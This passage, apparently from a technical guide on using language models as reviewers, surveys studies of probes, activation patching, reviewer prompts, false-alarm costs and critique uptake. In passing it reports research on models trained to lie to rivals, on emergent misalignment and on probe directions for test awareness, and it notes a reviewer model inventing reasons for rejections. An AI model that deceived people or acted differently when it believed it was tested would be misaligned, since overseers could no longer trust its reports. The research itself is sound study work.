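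Mazaheri and Mazaheri started with five models but dropped two, Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, because none of the three explicit instructions changed their false-alarm rates. They still ran the main comparison on both. The earlier audit made no clear difference to the smaller model, but it raised the larger model's false alarms by 1.6 points, a significant change in the opposite direction from the leniency in the other three. That leniency was therefore found only in models that already respond to framing, and someone using another model as a reviewer can't assume the effect will even go in the same direction.

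## Looking for a change in the model's internal states

When a model approves the clinic summary despite the incorrect figure of 25 percentage points, its verdict doesn't show whether it missed the error or detected it without reporting it. With an open model, a tester can record the numbers the model computes while producing its answer and check them for signs that it detected the error.

### Layers, positions and probes

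A model splits its prompt into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through several dozen layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions. Through attention, the numbers at "25" can reflect the 75% and the 60% in the sentences before it. The list at one position after one layer is an *internal state*. The model produces its next word from the state at the last position after the final layer.

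Nobody can spot an error by looking at thousands of numbers, so researchers train a probe. They record the states while the model reads many faulty and clean summaries, then fit one weight to each number in the list:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the state, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Training picks weights that give faulty summaries high scores and clean ones low scores. If the probe also separates summaries it was not trained on, the states must contain some information that differs between faulty and clean summaries. Training a probe for each layer and position shows where that information is available.

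An early example is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites it as evidence that probes of a model's internal states can show whether its answers are correct better than its own statements do. That result concerns the model's own answers, whereas a reviewer has to notice a conflict in a text.

### What the order of the prompt rules out

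In the models people use for reviewing, attention runs in one direction. The state at a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. The state at position i after layer k therefore depends only on the tokens up to that position:

h(i, k) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

If "act as a critical reviewer" comes after the clinic summary, it can't change the model's internal states at the summary's words, at any layer, because those states depend only on the tokens up to that point. It can only change states at later positions. If the instruction comes before the summary, the states at every word of the summary depend on it, so it can change all of them.

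So a role in the system message can affect how a model reads the work, while a role typed below a pasted document can't.

The order of the text within the work matters too. The 75% and the 60% come before "25", so the model's state at "25" can reflect the conflict. But if a paper's abstract has the wrong figure and a later table has the right one, the state at the abstract's figure can't reflect the conflict under any instruction, because the model hasn't reached the table yet. A tester who probed only at the altered number would find nothing and might conclude that the model had missed the error. Probing at the last word of the document avoids this.

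An instruction placed after the work can still change more than the wording of the review. As the model processes the instruction and writes any reasoning, it can attend back to the 75 and the 60 and subtract them for the first time. "Recalculate every difference" can therefore help without changing the model's internal states at the summary's words.

### Building the test

The tester needs the matched faulty and clean summaries again, with each instruction placed before the summary in one condition and after it in another. The instructions should include the auditor role, an irrelevant role, the check instruction and a neutral text, all with the same number of tokens so that each word of the summary keeps its position. When the instruction comes last, the probe's scores at the summary's words should be identical whichever instruction is used, apart from tiny rounding differences, and any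 larger difference means there is a mistake in the code.

The choice of training examples can change what a probe appears to show. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt gave the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the bit is 1" from "the expected answer is 1", because the two always agree in those conversations. In a Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, this probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which made it look as if the true bit had been hidden or lost. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples.

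A probe for errors can go wrong in the same way. If the tester trains it only on summaries that the model judged correctly, the model will have objected to every faulty summary and to no others, so the probe may learn to predict the model's verdict rather than detect the fault. The training examples should therefore include faulty summaries that the model accepted and sound ones that it rejected.

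The tester should then keep one probe fixed while changing the instruction. Jayabahu trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with one system prompt and applied it to 14 others, and its AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Training a new probe for each prompt gave values from 0.080 to 1.000, which would have suggested that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. On the prompt that gave 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986. A fixed probe can also fail if an instruction changes the pattern of numbers that represents the same information. If its score drops with one instruction, the tester should train another probe on examples from all the instructions before concluding that the information is no longer there.

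The next step is to compare the probe with the model's verdicts. A probe gives a graded score, so the verdict should be graded too, for example by taking the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this difference already contained most of the "hidden knowledge" in its verification task. The probe ranked items better than the difference did by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The models' thresholds for answering "yes" were in the wrong place, and moving them by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in the smaller model and from 85% to 94% in the larger. Comparing the probe with plain yes-or-no verdicts would therefore have made a badly placed threshold look like concealed detection. Across 90 prompt configurations,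 the threshold moved a great deal while the ranking barely changed.

To test what causes a verdict, which probes can't show, the tester copies internal states from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. The model reads the faulty summary once after the auditor role and once after the neutral text. The tester then repeats the neutral run but replaces the states at the summary's words with those from the auditor run. If the model now objects to the 25, the role worked at least partly by changing how the model read the summary. The tester should also repeat the procedure with the clean summary, because the copied states might make the model object to anything.

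It is best to replace the states at every layer. If the tester replaces them only at layer 16, the model has already used the original states to process the words of the request in the 15 layers below.

| Effect of the instruction | Probe at the end of the work | Graded verdicts | Copying the states at the work's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better encoding | Separates faulty from clean work better | Separate them better | Transfers the gain |
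| Better readout | Unchanged | Separate them better | Transfers nothing |
| Both | Separates them better | Separate them better | Transfers part of the gain |
| Better encoding that the answer doesn't use | Separates them better | Unchanged | No gain to transfer |
| Neither | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the model may flag more or less readily | No gain to transfer |

"Readout" in this table includes any checking the model does after the end of the work, so better readout can still mean that the model found something new.

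Outsiders can't record the internal states of commercial models such as Claude or GPT, but they can place the reviewer instruction before or after the work being reviewed. If the instruction improves the verdicts just as much when it comes after the work, the gain can be explained without assuming that the model processed the work differently. A larger gain when the instruction comes first would suggest that it did, provided both versions put the instruction in the same type of message (system or user).

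None of the experiments below puts a reviewer instruction through all of these steps.

### Playing Darwin and playing a reviewer

If a role can change what a model represents as true, the change should appear when the model plays a historical figure. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 personas: ten historical people, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from particular eras. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the person would have rejected, also false and on the same topics. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated some tests on Qwen 3 8B.

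They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false ordinary statements, then read the model's internal state at the last word of each persona statement. In the prompted condition, the system message gave the role before the statement, so the role could have changed that state.

When prompted, Llama took on the assigned identity in every answer to questions about its name, era and occupation. But the probe's scores for claims the persona believed stayed close to its scores for claims the persona rejected. The prompt did raise the scores of the believed claims slightly relative to the rejected ones, and this held for all 15 personas. The average difference was 0.86, apparently in the probe's raw units, which makes it hard to compare with the results for training.

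For training, Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which false statements score 0 on average and true statements score 1. They also tested whether the model would defend a false claim when told that many experts disagree, and whether it would later reason from the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
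| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on self-descriptions in that character's voice. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case of medical advice. The 0.28 shift for emergent misalignment comes from different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The 0.12 is also uncertain, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere give the same figure for the gap between believed and rejected claims at another layer.

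The study's results also depended on the choice of probe. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often. A retrained probe showed that these facts had moved towards "false", but the original probe did not. The original probe had been trained on plain text. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to statements in Llama's chat format, it was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, though it reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. A tester who used this probe at layer 30 on chat-format statements would have found no information about truth under any prompt.

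This study found that a persona has a small effect on how a model represents known facts, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect of a reviewer role on errors that take some checking to find. To play Darwin well, a model has to assert things it represents as false, so it makes sense that its own representation of the facts stays the same, but playing a reviewer doesn't require asserting falsehoods. The model also learned about the aether in training, whereas it has to calculate that this clinic's difference is 15 points. A reviewer role could prompt it to do a calculation it would otherwise skip.

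### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Laubrock compared probes with answers in six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and in the assistants that developers had trained from them. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Two thirds of the way through the layers, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries.

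The d′ values for the models' own answers were mostly near 0, and some were well below it. As an assistant, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it leaned towards "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI ones. A misplaced threshold can't put texts in the wrong order, so Villuri and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover such cases.

A classifier that used only word frequencies predicted who had written the texts at least as well as the probes did, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the models had identified the writers.

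Laubrock's second task is closer to finding errors. The models had to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. Probes at the last position separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but some models' answers did not. The base version of OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of 0.80, and that of Apertus 1.5 8B had −0.88. After training on example conversations, their scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54 respectively, where 4.54 was the highest possible score. So the training improved these two models' answers without adding anything the probes could detect.

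In the tests just described, the question came before the statement. When the statement came first, the base models' d′ fell to −0.14 and −2.13, while the trained models did about as well as before. Moving a request from before the material to after it can therefore matter a lot in one version of a model and hardly at all in another. The drop doesn't show whether the question had changed the states at the statement's words, because the probes for this task read only the last position. The tests also used a question rather than a reviewer role.

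#### Swapping states between versions of a model

To locate the effect of training, Laubrock copied states between the base models and their trained versions. On the textbook summaries, training had lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying the base model's states at layer 16 of 32 into the trained model raised d′ to 0.41 when the states were those at the positions after the text. Copying the states at the words of the text did not raise it (d′ = −0.11). OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

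Results varied more at lower layers. For authorship, copying the trained model's states at the words of the text into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the change at layers 2 to 12 in Apertus, but none in OLMo 2. For the negated statements, copying the states at the statement's words transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 in OLMo 2, but at most 23% at any layer in Apertus. From about the middle of the network onward, the positions after the text carried the change in both tasks. Those positions already contain information from the text by then, so the swap shows where the change is at that depth, but not which step produced it.

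Training alters a model's weights and could have changed the states at any position, so the order of the input didn't guarantee Laubrock's result the way it would for an instruction placed after the text. It is less clear whether the result holds for instructions placed before the text, though Laubrock cites Waldis and colleagues (2026), who found that instructions change how a model expresses information more than how it encodes it.

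Galea Curmi and Wilde's security prompt hinted that many of the scanner's flags would be wrong, and one of Laubrock's prompt changes was similar. Telling the model that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either percentage. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A sentence in a reviewer prompt about how common errors are would probably belong in the last row of the table of outcomes.

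A better readout can also work for only some kinds of text. When Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to a training run of OLMo 2, the model's d′ was 2.18 on the newspaper segments, up from −0.06 without them, and −0.58 on the chat messages, down from 0.04. Probe results at the words of the texts hardly changed. The model had learned to rely on features that mark AI writing in news, but in chat messages those features indicated the wrong label. Litvak's phishing prompts failed in a similar way when attackers made the domains match.

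### A pattern that makes a verifier stricter

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to reviewing. The models in the study checked mathematical solutions by writing a paragraph about each step, then either named the first wrong step or accepted the whole solution. When Qwen3-8B wrongly approved a step, its paragraph tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it, so Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model leaned towards approving or rejecting a step before it began the paragraph.

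To test this, they ran the model 16 times on each faulty solution and kept the solutions where it found the error in some runs and accepted everything in others. They recorded the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. They then subtracted the average state before a mistaken approval from the average state before a correct objection, which gave a pattern of numbers for strictness. Adding this pattern at every paragraph break in new reviews cut the number of faulty solutions the model accepted by up to 33.3%. A pattern for leniency, made in the same way from correct solutions, cut wrongful rejections by up to 56.5%. The effects were concentrated around layer 22 of 36.

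The paragraph breaks are in the model's own review, after the solution, so intervening there can't have changed how the model first read the work. But it changed more than the final verdict. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues print, the stricter model redoes the sum and gets the right result. An apparent change in threshold can therefore affect whether a model does a check at all. As usual, adding the strictness pattern everywhere also made the model reject more correct solutions.

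Zhou and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the models to be more critical, so their study is also useful to people who can't alter a model's internal states. The table shows their results converted into hits and false alarms, averaged over four sets of problems. An answer counted as a hit only if the model named the right step.

| Model and method | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, basic prompt | 12.0% | 14.5% |
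| Qwen3-1.7B, more critical prompt | 16.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more critical prompt and selective steering | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 55.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, more critical prompt | 60.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, more critical prompt and selective steering | 63.7% | 16.4% |

The critical prompt raised the smaller model's hit rate by four points and its false alarm rate by 25. In the larger model, hits rose by five points while false alarms fell slightly. The same prompt made the smaller model much more likely to object, but apparently helped the larger one distinguish faulty work from correct work. Model size may not fully explain the difference. On harder competition problems, with a different critical prompt and extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B's hit rate rose from 12.8% to 18.0% and its false alarm rate from 6.0% to 21.4%. Zhou and colleagues adapted both critical prompts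 from earlier work and found that they did not transfer well between benchmarks, so the results can't be attributed to the demand for criticism alone.

The selective steering in the table relied on a probe. Before the model wrote its review, the probe used the model's internal states at the prompt to estimate whether the solution was correct. The software then pushed the model towards strictness or leniency, or left it alone. This worked better than the critical prompt, which suggests that the states contained information about correctness that the model wasn't fully using in its verdicts. Some of the gain must also come from the labelled solutions used to train the probe, which gave the system information that the reviewing model didn't have.

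A natural next experiment would measure how far the instruction "be more critical" moves the model's internal states along the strictness pattern, and whether it moves them further for faulty solutions than for correct ones. Equal movement would explain a rise in false alarms, while larger movement for faulty solutions would mean that the instruction had helped the model distinguish them from correct ones.

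### The trace that a role leaves

A tester who finds that "you are a senior auditor" changes a model's internal states still knows little about what errors it detects. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) studied how role prompts for six occupations changed the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they subtracted the model's state under its default prompt from its state under a role prompt. They averaged these differences over 90 questions to get a *role vector* for each occupation.

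The vectors passed nearly every test of whether they represented the role reliably. Thirty vectors extracted separately for the same role pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosines of 0.90 or more. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Each vector was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even for roles as similar as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. On average, vectors built from questions inside and outside the role's field resembled each other more than they resembled the vectors of other roles. The exception was the cashier in Llama, for which only 10% of the vectors from questions outside the field pointed to the right role at one temperature.

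Adding a role vector to the model's internal states, without a role prompt, worked much better in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, the share of answers that a judging model rated as coherent and fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, about what the prompt alone achieved. In Llama, the share rose by at most seven percentage points, well below the effect of the prompt, and there was no clear effect at two of the three temperatures. Llama's vectors were as stable as Qwen's, so finding a stable vector for a role doesn't guarantee that the vector controls what the model does.

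The judge assessed how well an answer expressed the occupation, which is roughly what a reader notices when a review "sounds like" an auditor's. None of these measurements counted errors. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length was common to all six roles. If the same were true of an auditor's vector, much of the change from the neutral prompt would have nothing to do with auditing. Comparing the auditor's vector with the furniture designer's would test this.

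Sampedro Mazon and colleagues describe an earlier study that did measure performance. In it, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered models with features taken from two role prompts, one of them for a mathematics teacher. In most settings, this produced more correct answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions than the role prompt did. This suggests that features taken from a role prompt can help a model with a task, but answering questions correctly is a different task from noticing errors in someone else's answers.

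### When a probe reads the wrong thing

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. The secret bit in Jayabahu's game was written in the prompt, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. The main safeguard against this is copying states between runs. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it could be at another layer or position, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. The final-layer probe in Chen and colleagues' relabelling experiment did not predict which replies would name the error, but the models may still have registered it.

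Wording is a more common problem. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined patterns in a model's internal states that are meant to indicate test awareness. Researchers find these patterns by comparing the model's states under prompts that announce a test with its states under ordinary prompts. Noël wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Two patterns made with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two made with different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. The wording also determined whether test awareness seemed to rise or fall with model size. For three of the combinations, the correlation between size and measured awareness across four models was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

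A pattern derived by comparing "senior auditor" prompts with neutral ones could depend heavily on those words. Using several wordings of each instruction would help, but adding more documents to the test wouldn't. The probe for errors should be trained to distinguish faulty work from clean work, not one prompt from another.

A probe can also rely on superficial cues in the work being reviewed. If the wrong differences planted in the clinic summaries tend to be larger than the correct ones, the probe can succeed by scoring large numbers as errors. Each number should therefore appear about equally often as a correct figure and as a wrong one. Training a simple classifier on the words and numbers alone, as Laubrock did, shows how much of the probe's success is possible without a language model.

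Probes can fail badly on kinds of material they weren't trained on. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, it put them in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the models tested. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain geographic statements did even worse on negated ones, at −1.28 and −1.43, apparently because it responded to whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". A probe trained on altered numbers might likewise miss a reversed conclusion or a deleted sentence. Testing the probe on a type of error left out of its training examples would show whether it generalizes beyond the errors it was trained on.

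## Deciding which reviewer and which instructions to use

A test measures how often a reviewer flags faulty items and how often it flags clean ones. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common faults are in real work and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Tests often contain equal numbers of faulty and clean items, which is rare in real work.

### From rates to counts

In this invented example, a group of clinics checks 1,000 summaries, of which 5% are faulty. Its current prompt has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Adding a role raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 25%.

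| | Current prompt | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found (of 50) | 45 | 47.5 |
| Clean summaries flagged (of 950) | 95 | 237.5 |
| All flags | 140 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 17% |

Averaged over many batches, the role finds 2.5 more faults and produces 142.5 more wrong flags, or 57 for every extra fault. If half of the 1,000 summaries were faulty, the same rates would mean 25 more faults and 75 more wrong flags, or three for every extra fault. The role would lower *precision*, the share of flags that are right, from 90% to 79%. Anyone who judged the role by such a balanced test would badly underestimate the work it creates.

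### What a flag has to be worth

Let p be the chance that an item is faulty, given what the reviewer has found. Flagging the item costs F if it is clean, and passing it costs M if it is faulty. Flagging has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of a fault. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with odds above 1 to 10, which means p is above about 9%.

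This rule should be applied only to the flags that the role adds, because the clinics would get most of the correct flags without it. Of the 145 flags that the role adds, only 2.5 are right, so the odds are 1 to 57. The odds for all flags with the role are 1 to 5 (17% are right), which makes adding it look more useful than it is. The role is worth adding only if a miss does more than 57 times as much harm as a false alarm.

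In practice, somebody also has to check the correct flags. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI allows for this in its code reviewer. A flag's value is the expected saving from a correct finding, minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking a flag takes half an hour and a false alarm does no other harm. The role's 145 extra flags would then take 72.5 hours to check and reveal 2.5 faults, so the role would be worth using only if catching a fault saved more than 29 hours of work.

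False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop reading the flags. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower hit rate because, they argued, users will bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

### When a readier reviewer is the right choice

A reviewer that flags more readily is still the better choice when misses are bad enough compared with false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinics should add the role. They still shouldn't have a person check every summary, because only 2.5 of the 715 summaries left unflagged with the role would be faulty. That is one faulty summary for every 285 sound ones, so checking them all would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 285 times as bad as a false alarm.

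The reviewer role can also be the better choice when a second step removes false alarms with little effort. If a filter kept 95% of the correct flags and discarded 80% of the wrong ones, the role would add about 2.4 faults and 28.5 wrong flags, or 12 wrong flags for each fault instead of 57. This assumes the filter works equally well on the extra flags. A filter that uses the same model might repeat the reviewer's mistakes, which is a reason to use something other than a second opinion. For example, the verification step in Anthropic's Code Review service checks each candidate finding against how the code behaves.

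Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive checks acceptable when training a model to write code, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. They warn against using the same checker for deployed reviews, where it has to guess what the programmer intended.

A user who wants a reviewer to report more problems can instruct it to do so. OpenAI's reviewer reported fewer findings when its guidelines restricted it to serious problems it was sure of, and more when it was instructed to report everything it could find. If a model has to filter its own findings, Anthropic recommends giving it a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a test failure, instead of a word like "important". A role such as "senior auditor" doesn't specify a threshold, so the model has to infer one.

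### Changing the reviewer instead of the wording

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, published in September 2026, Faizan Tanveer kept the reviewer prompt the same and changed the reviewing model. The answering model was always Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. All the answers were numbers, so software could grade them exactly.

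The reviewers were Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problems and the last 2,000 characters of each of the same 100 solutions, but not the correct answers. It accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a critique. After a rejection, Gemini could revise its answer once.

| | No review | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
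|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | – | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | – | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers made wrong | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but its gain of six points could be chance (p = 0.146). The gain of 12 points with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). The study therefore shows that review by gpt-oss-20b was better than no review. It doesn't show that it was better than self-review, because the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers isn't significant (p = 0.238).

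Tanveer calls gpt-oss-20b the cheaper reviewer, but it used more tokens per problem than self-review. Each additional correct answer took about 23,700 extra tokens with gpt-oss-20b and 25,600 with self-review, so any substantial saving would have to come from a lower price per token.

#### Why detecting more errors didn't help more

Part of the explanation is that Gemini rejected answers too readily. With the log-linear correction, its d′ as a reviewer was 1.41 and its criterion −0.32, while gpt-oss-20b had a d′ of 2.06 and a criterion of 0.88. Gemini's higher detection rate therefore came from a lower threshold, not from better judgement. (The 2.06 is imprecise, because it depends on a single false rejection.)

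But false rejections account for only three points of the six-point difference in final accuracy, because Gemini usually kept its correct answers even when they were rejected. The other three points come from repairs. Self-review rejected 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but led to three fewer repairs. After 23 of self-review's 41 correct rejections, Gemini replaced one wrong answer with another, and after nine it changed nothing.

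A rejection helps the answering model only if the critique leads it to the right answer, and Gemini had failed to solve the problem before it wrote its critique. Some of Gemini's critiques also gave invented reasons. For example, it rejected a correct answer of 17 by citing a theorem about circles that did not apply, then changed the answer to 7. gpt-oss-20b may also have caught mostly errors that were easy to fix. Comparing the repairs of errors that both reviewers caught would help separate these explanations.

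Replacing Gemini with gpt-oss-20b changed both the reviewer's family and its ability, so the gain can't be credited to a different family alone. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances, so the model might have caught more than 27 errors without the limit. Llama often returned no text when given a longer prompt.

#### When a correct critique goes unused

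A good critique can also fail because the answering model ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. In one, the copies acted as planner, solver and reviewer. In the other, three equal peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

The separate reviewer's warnings were right more often than the peers' (86.1% against 64.4%), but the answer changed after only 33.6% of its correct warnings, compared with 93.5% of the peers'. Final accuracy was 85.2% with the separate reviewer and 89.2% with the peers. The two systems differ in many ways, so uptake of warnings may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, but placing the critique directly in the solver's working text partly improved uptake.

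When a model changes its answer, the new one is often wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, in which models either debated one another or reviewed their own answers. Between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong, depending on the combination. Almost all the answers they replaced were wrong too, so the changes seldom replaced a correct answer. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems, 84% of their changes produced wrong answers, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

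Changes to code can do more harm, because an agent that acts on a review may alter parts that already worked. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a system in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third made the fixes. Average scores didn't change significantly. When Claude Sonnet made the fixes, it changed an average of 46 lines after reading a detailed review and 19 after reading a summary. The stronger Claude Opus changed 11 and 9. In one task, the detailed review led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 of 17 to 8. Telling Sonnet to fix only what it was confident about prevented the worst failures.

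A tester can count correct flags when the reviewer reports to a person. If an agent acts on the flags, the tester also has to compare the finished work with and without the review.

### What the alternatives add

Role wording adds no facts about the work. Other changes to a review add something more definite.

| Change | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions | Comparisons the model might have skipped | The model may neglect faults that the questions don't cover. |
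| New conversation | Distance from the reasoning that produced the work | The reviewer may lack context that it needs. |
| Different model | Different knowledge and different habitual errors | It may be a worse reviewer than the author. |
| Tests or tools | New evidence | The tests may not cover the fault. |

#### Specific questions

Added checks roughly doubled the share of planted errors that Alharbi's models found in papers, but false alarms weren't measured. The secure-code-review system *iCodeReviewer* offers evidence on both detection and false alarms. Senior developers wrote 38 "prompt experts" for it, each covering one kind of security flaw. Software parses the program and runs only the experts that could apply. For example, it skips the memory-leak expert if the code never allocates memory. With the overflow expert, the system flags a calculation that might overflow only if the result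 controls something sensitive, such as an array index, and the code doesn't check the inputs.

The researchers tested the system with Qwen2.5 72B on 345 programs with real flaws and 337 that developers had confirmed to be false positives. They then replaced each expert's procedure with a single question about whether a flaw existed.

| | With prompt experts | With single questions |
|---|---|---|
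| Real flaws found | 62.68% | 43.30% |
| Flags that were right | 75.48% | 75.26% |
| F1 | 63.98% | 47.17% |

The experts found far more flaws, and their flags were no less reliable. A lower threshold alone would probably not achieve this. The single-question version still selected the relevant kinds of flaw for each program, so the gain came from the detailed procedure rather than from that selection.

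A list of topics without a procedure did worse than no list. Qwen found 30.77% of the flaws when one prompt listed all the flaw types, compared with 41.31% when it was asked to name any flaws it saw. Its flags were also less often correct with the list. "Recalculate every difference between two percentages" is therefore probably a better instruction than "look for numerical errors, logical errors and unsupported claims". But this evidence comes from one company's private data and a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

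#### A new conversation or a different model

Starting a new conversation takes little effort, and it avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own code in the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends a reviewer that sees only the changes and the criteria for judging them. It also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. A new conversation doesn't prevent this, so the prompt should limit findings to problems with correctness or the stated requirements.

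A different model may notice errors that the model that wrote the answer tends to miss, as gpt-oss-20b apparently did for Gemini, but a weaker model may add nothing. Llama accepted a solution whose answer was 6 when the correct answer was 133, and its review only restated the faulty reasoning in fluent prose. Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the number of tokens and changed none of Gemini's final answers. Before building anything, a tester can check whether a candidate reviewer would help by giving it the same faulty and clean items as the current one.

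#### Tests and tools

If the clinic had recorded attendance wrongly before writing its summary, the text would be internally consistent, and a reviewer who saw only the text could not find the mistake under any instructions. A reviewer with access to the appointment records could. In code review, the models Jin and Chen tested rejected far fewer correct programs once a further step ran the code.

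Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code repository and could run code. When they changed the guidelines instead, catching more problems meant raising more false alarms. They were evaluating their own product, and they present these results in charts with few numbers in the text. Still, signal detection theory predicts this difference between adding evidence and shifting a threshold.

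If a team has a limited testing budget, it makes sense to try tests and tools first where they exist, then specific checks in a new conversation. A role is easy to add afterwards, but the team should keep it only if it improves on a prompt that already includes the checks.

### What developers advise for current models

Most of the experiments above used models that are no longer the strongest, and no published study seems to isolate the effect of reviewer wording on the newest ones. The closest substitute is the developers' documentation, which rarely includes numbers.

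Anthropic's current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends giving the model a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". The older guide claimed that a role enhances accuracy, but the current advice omits this claim. To catch errors, the current guide suggests asking the model to verify its answer against stated test criteria before it finishes, and describes this as reliable, especially for coding and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked.

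Old prompts can therefore hinder new models. Anthropic's advice to delete verification instructions for Opus 5 also covers verification steps built into the surrounding software. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), such software contains assumptions about what a model can't do alone that go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because detailed process instructions can narrow the model's search.

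This advice seems to conflict with the results for detailed checks, but in the peer-review benchmark, GPT-5.5 did best with the longest prompt in only one of the two fields. The best level of detail may therefore depend on the work as well as the model, and a particular team can't determine it from either developer's guide.

### A procedure for adopting a reviewer prompt

1. **Estimate the costs and the share of faulty work before testing.** Have people check a random sample of real items, including ones that the current reviewer would pass. Finding 10 faulty items in a sample of 200 suggests a rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 9%, so repeat the later calculations for both ends of that range.

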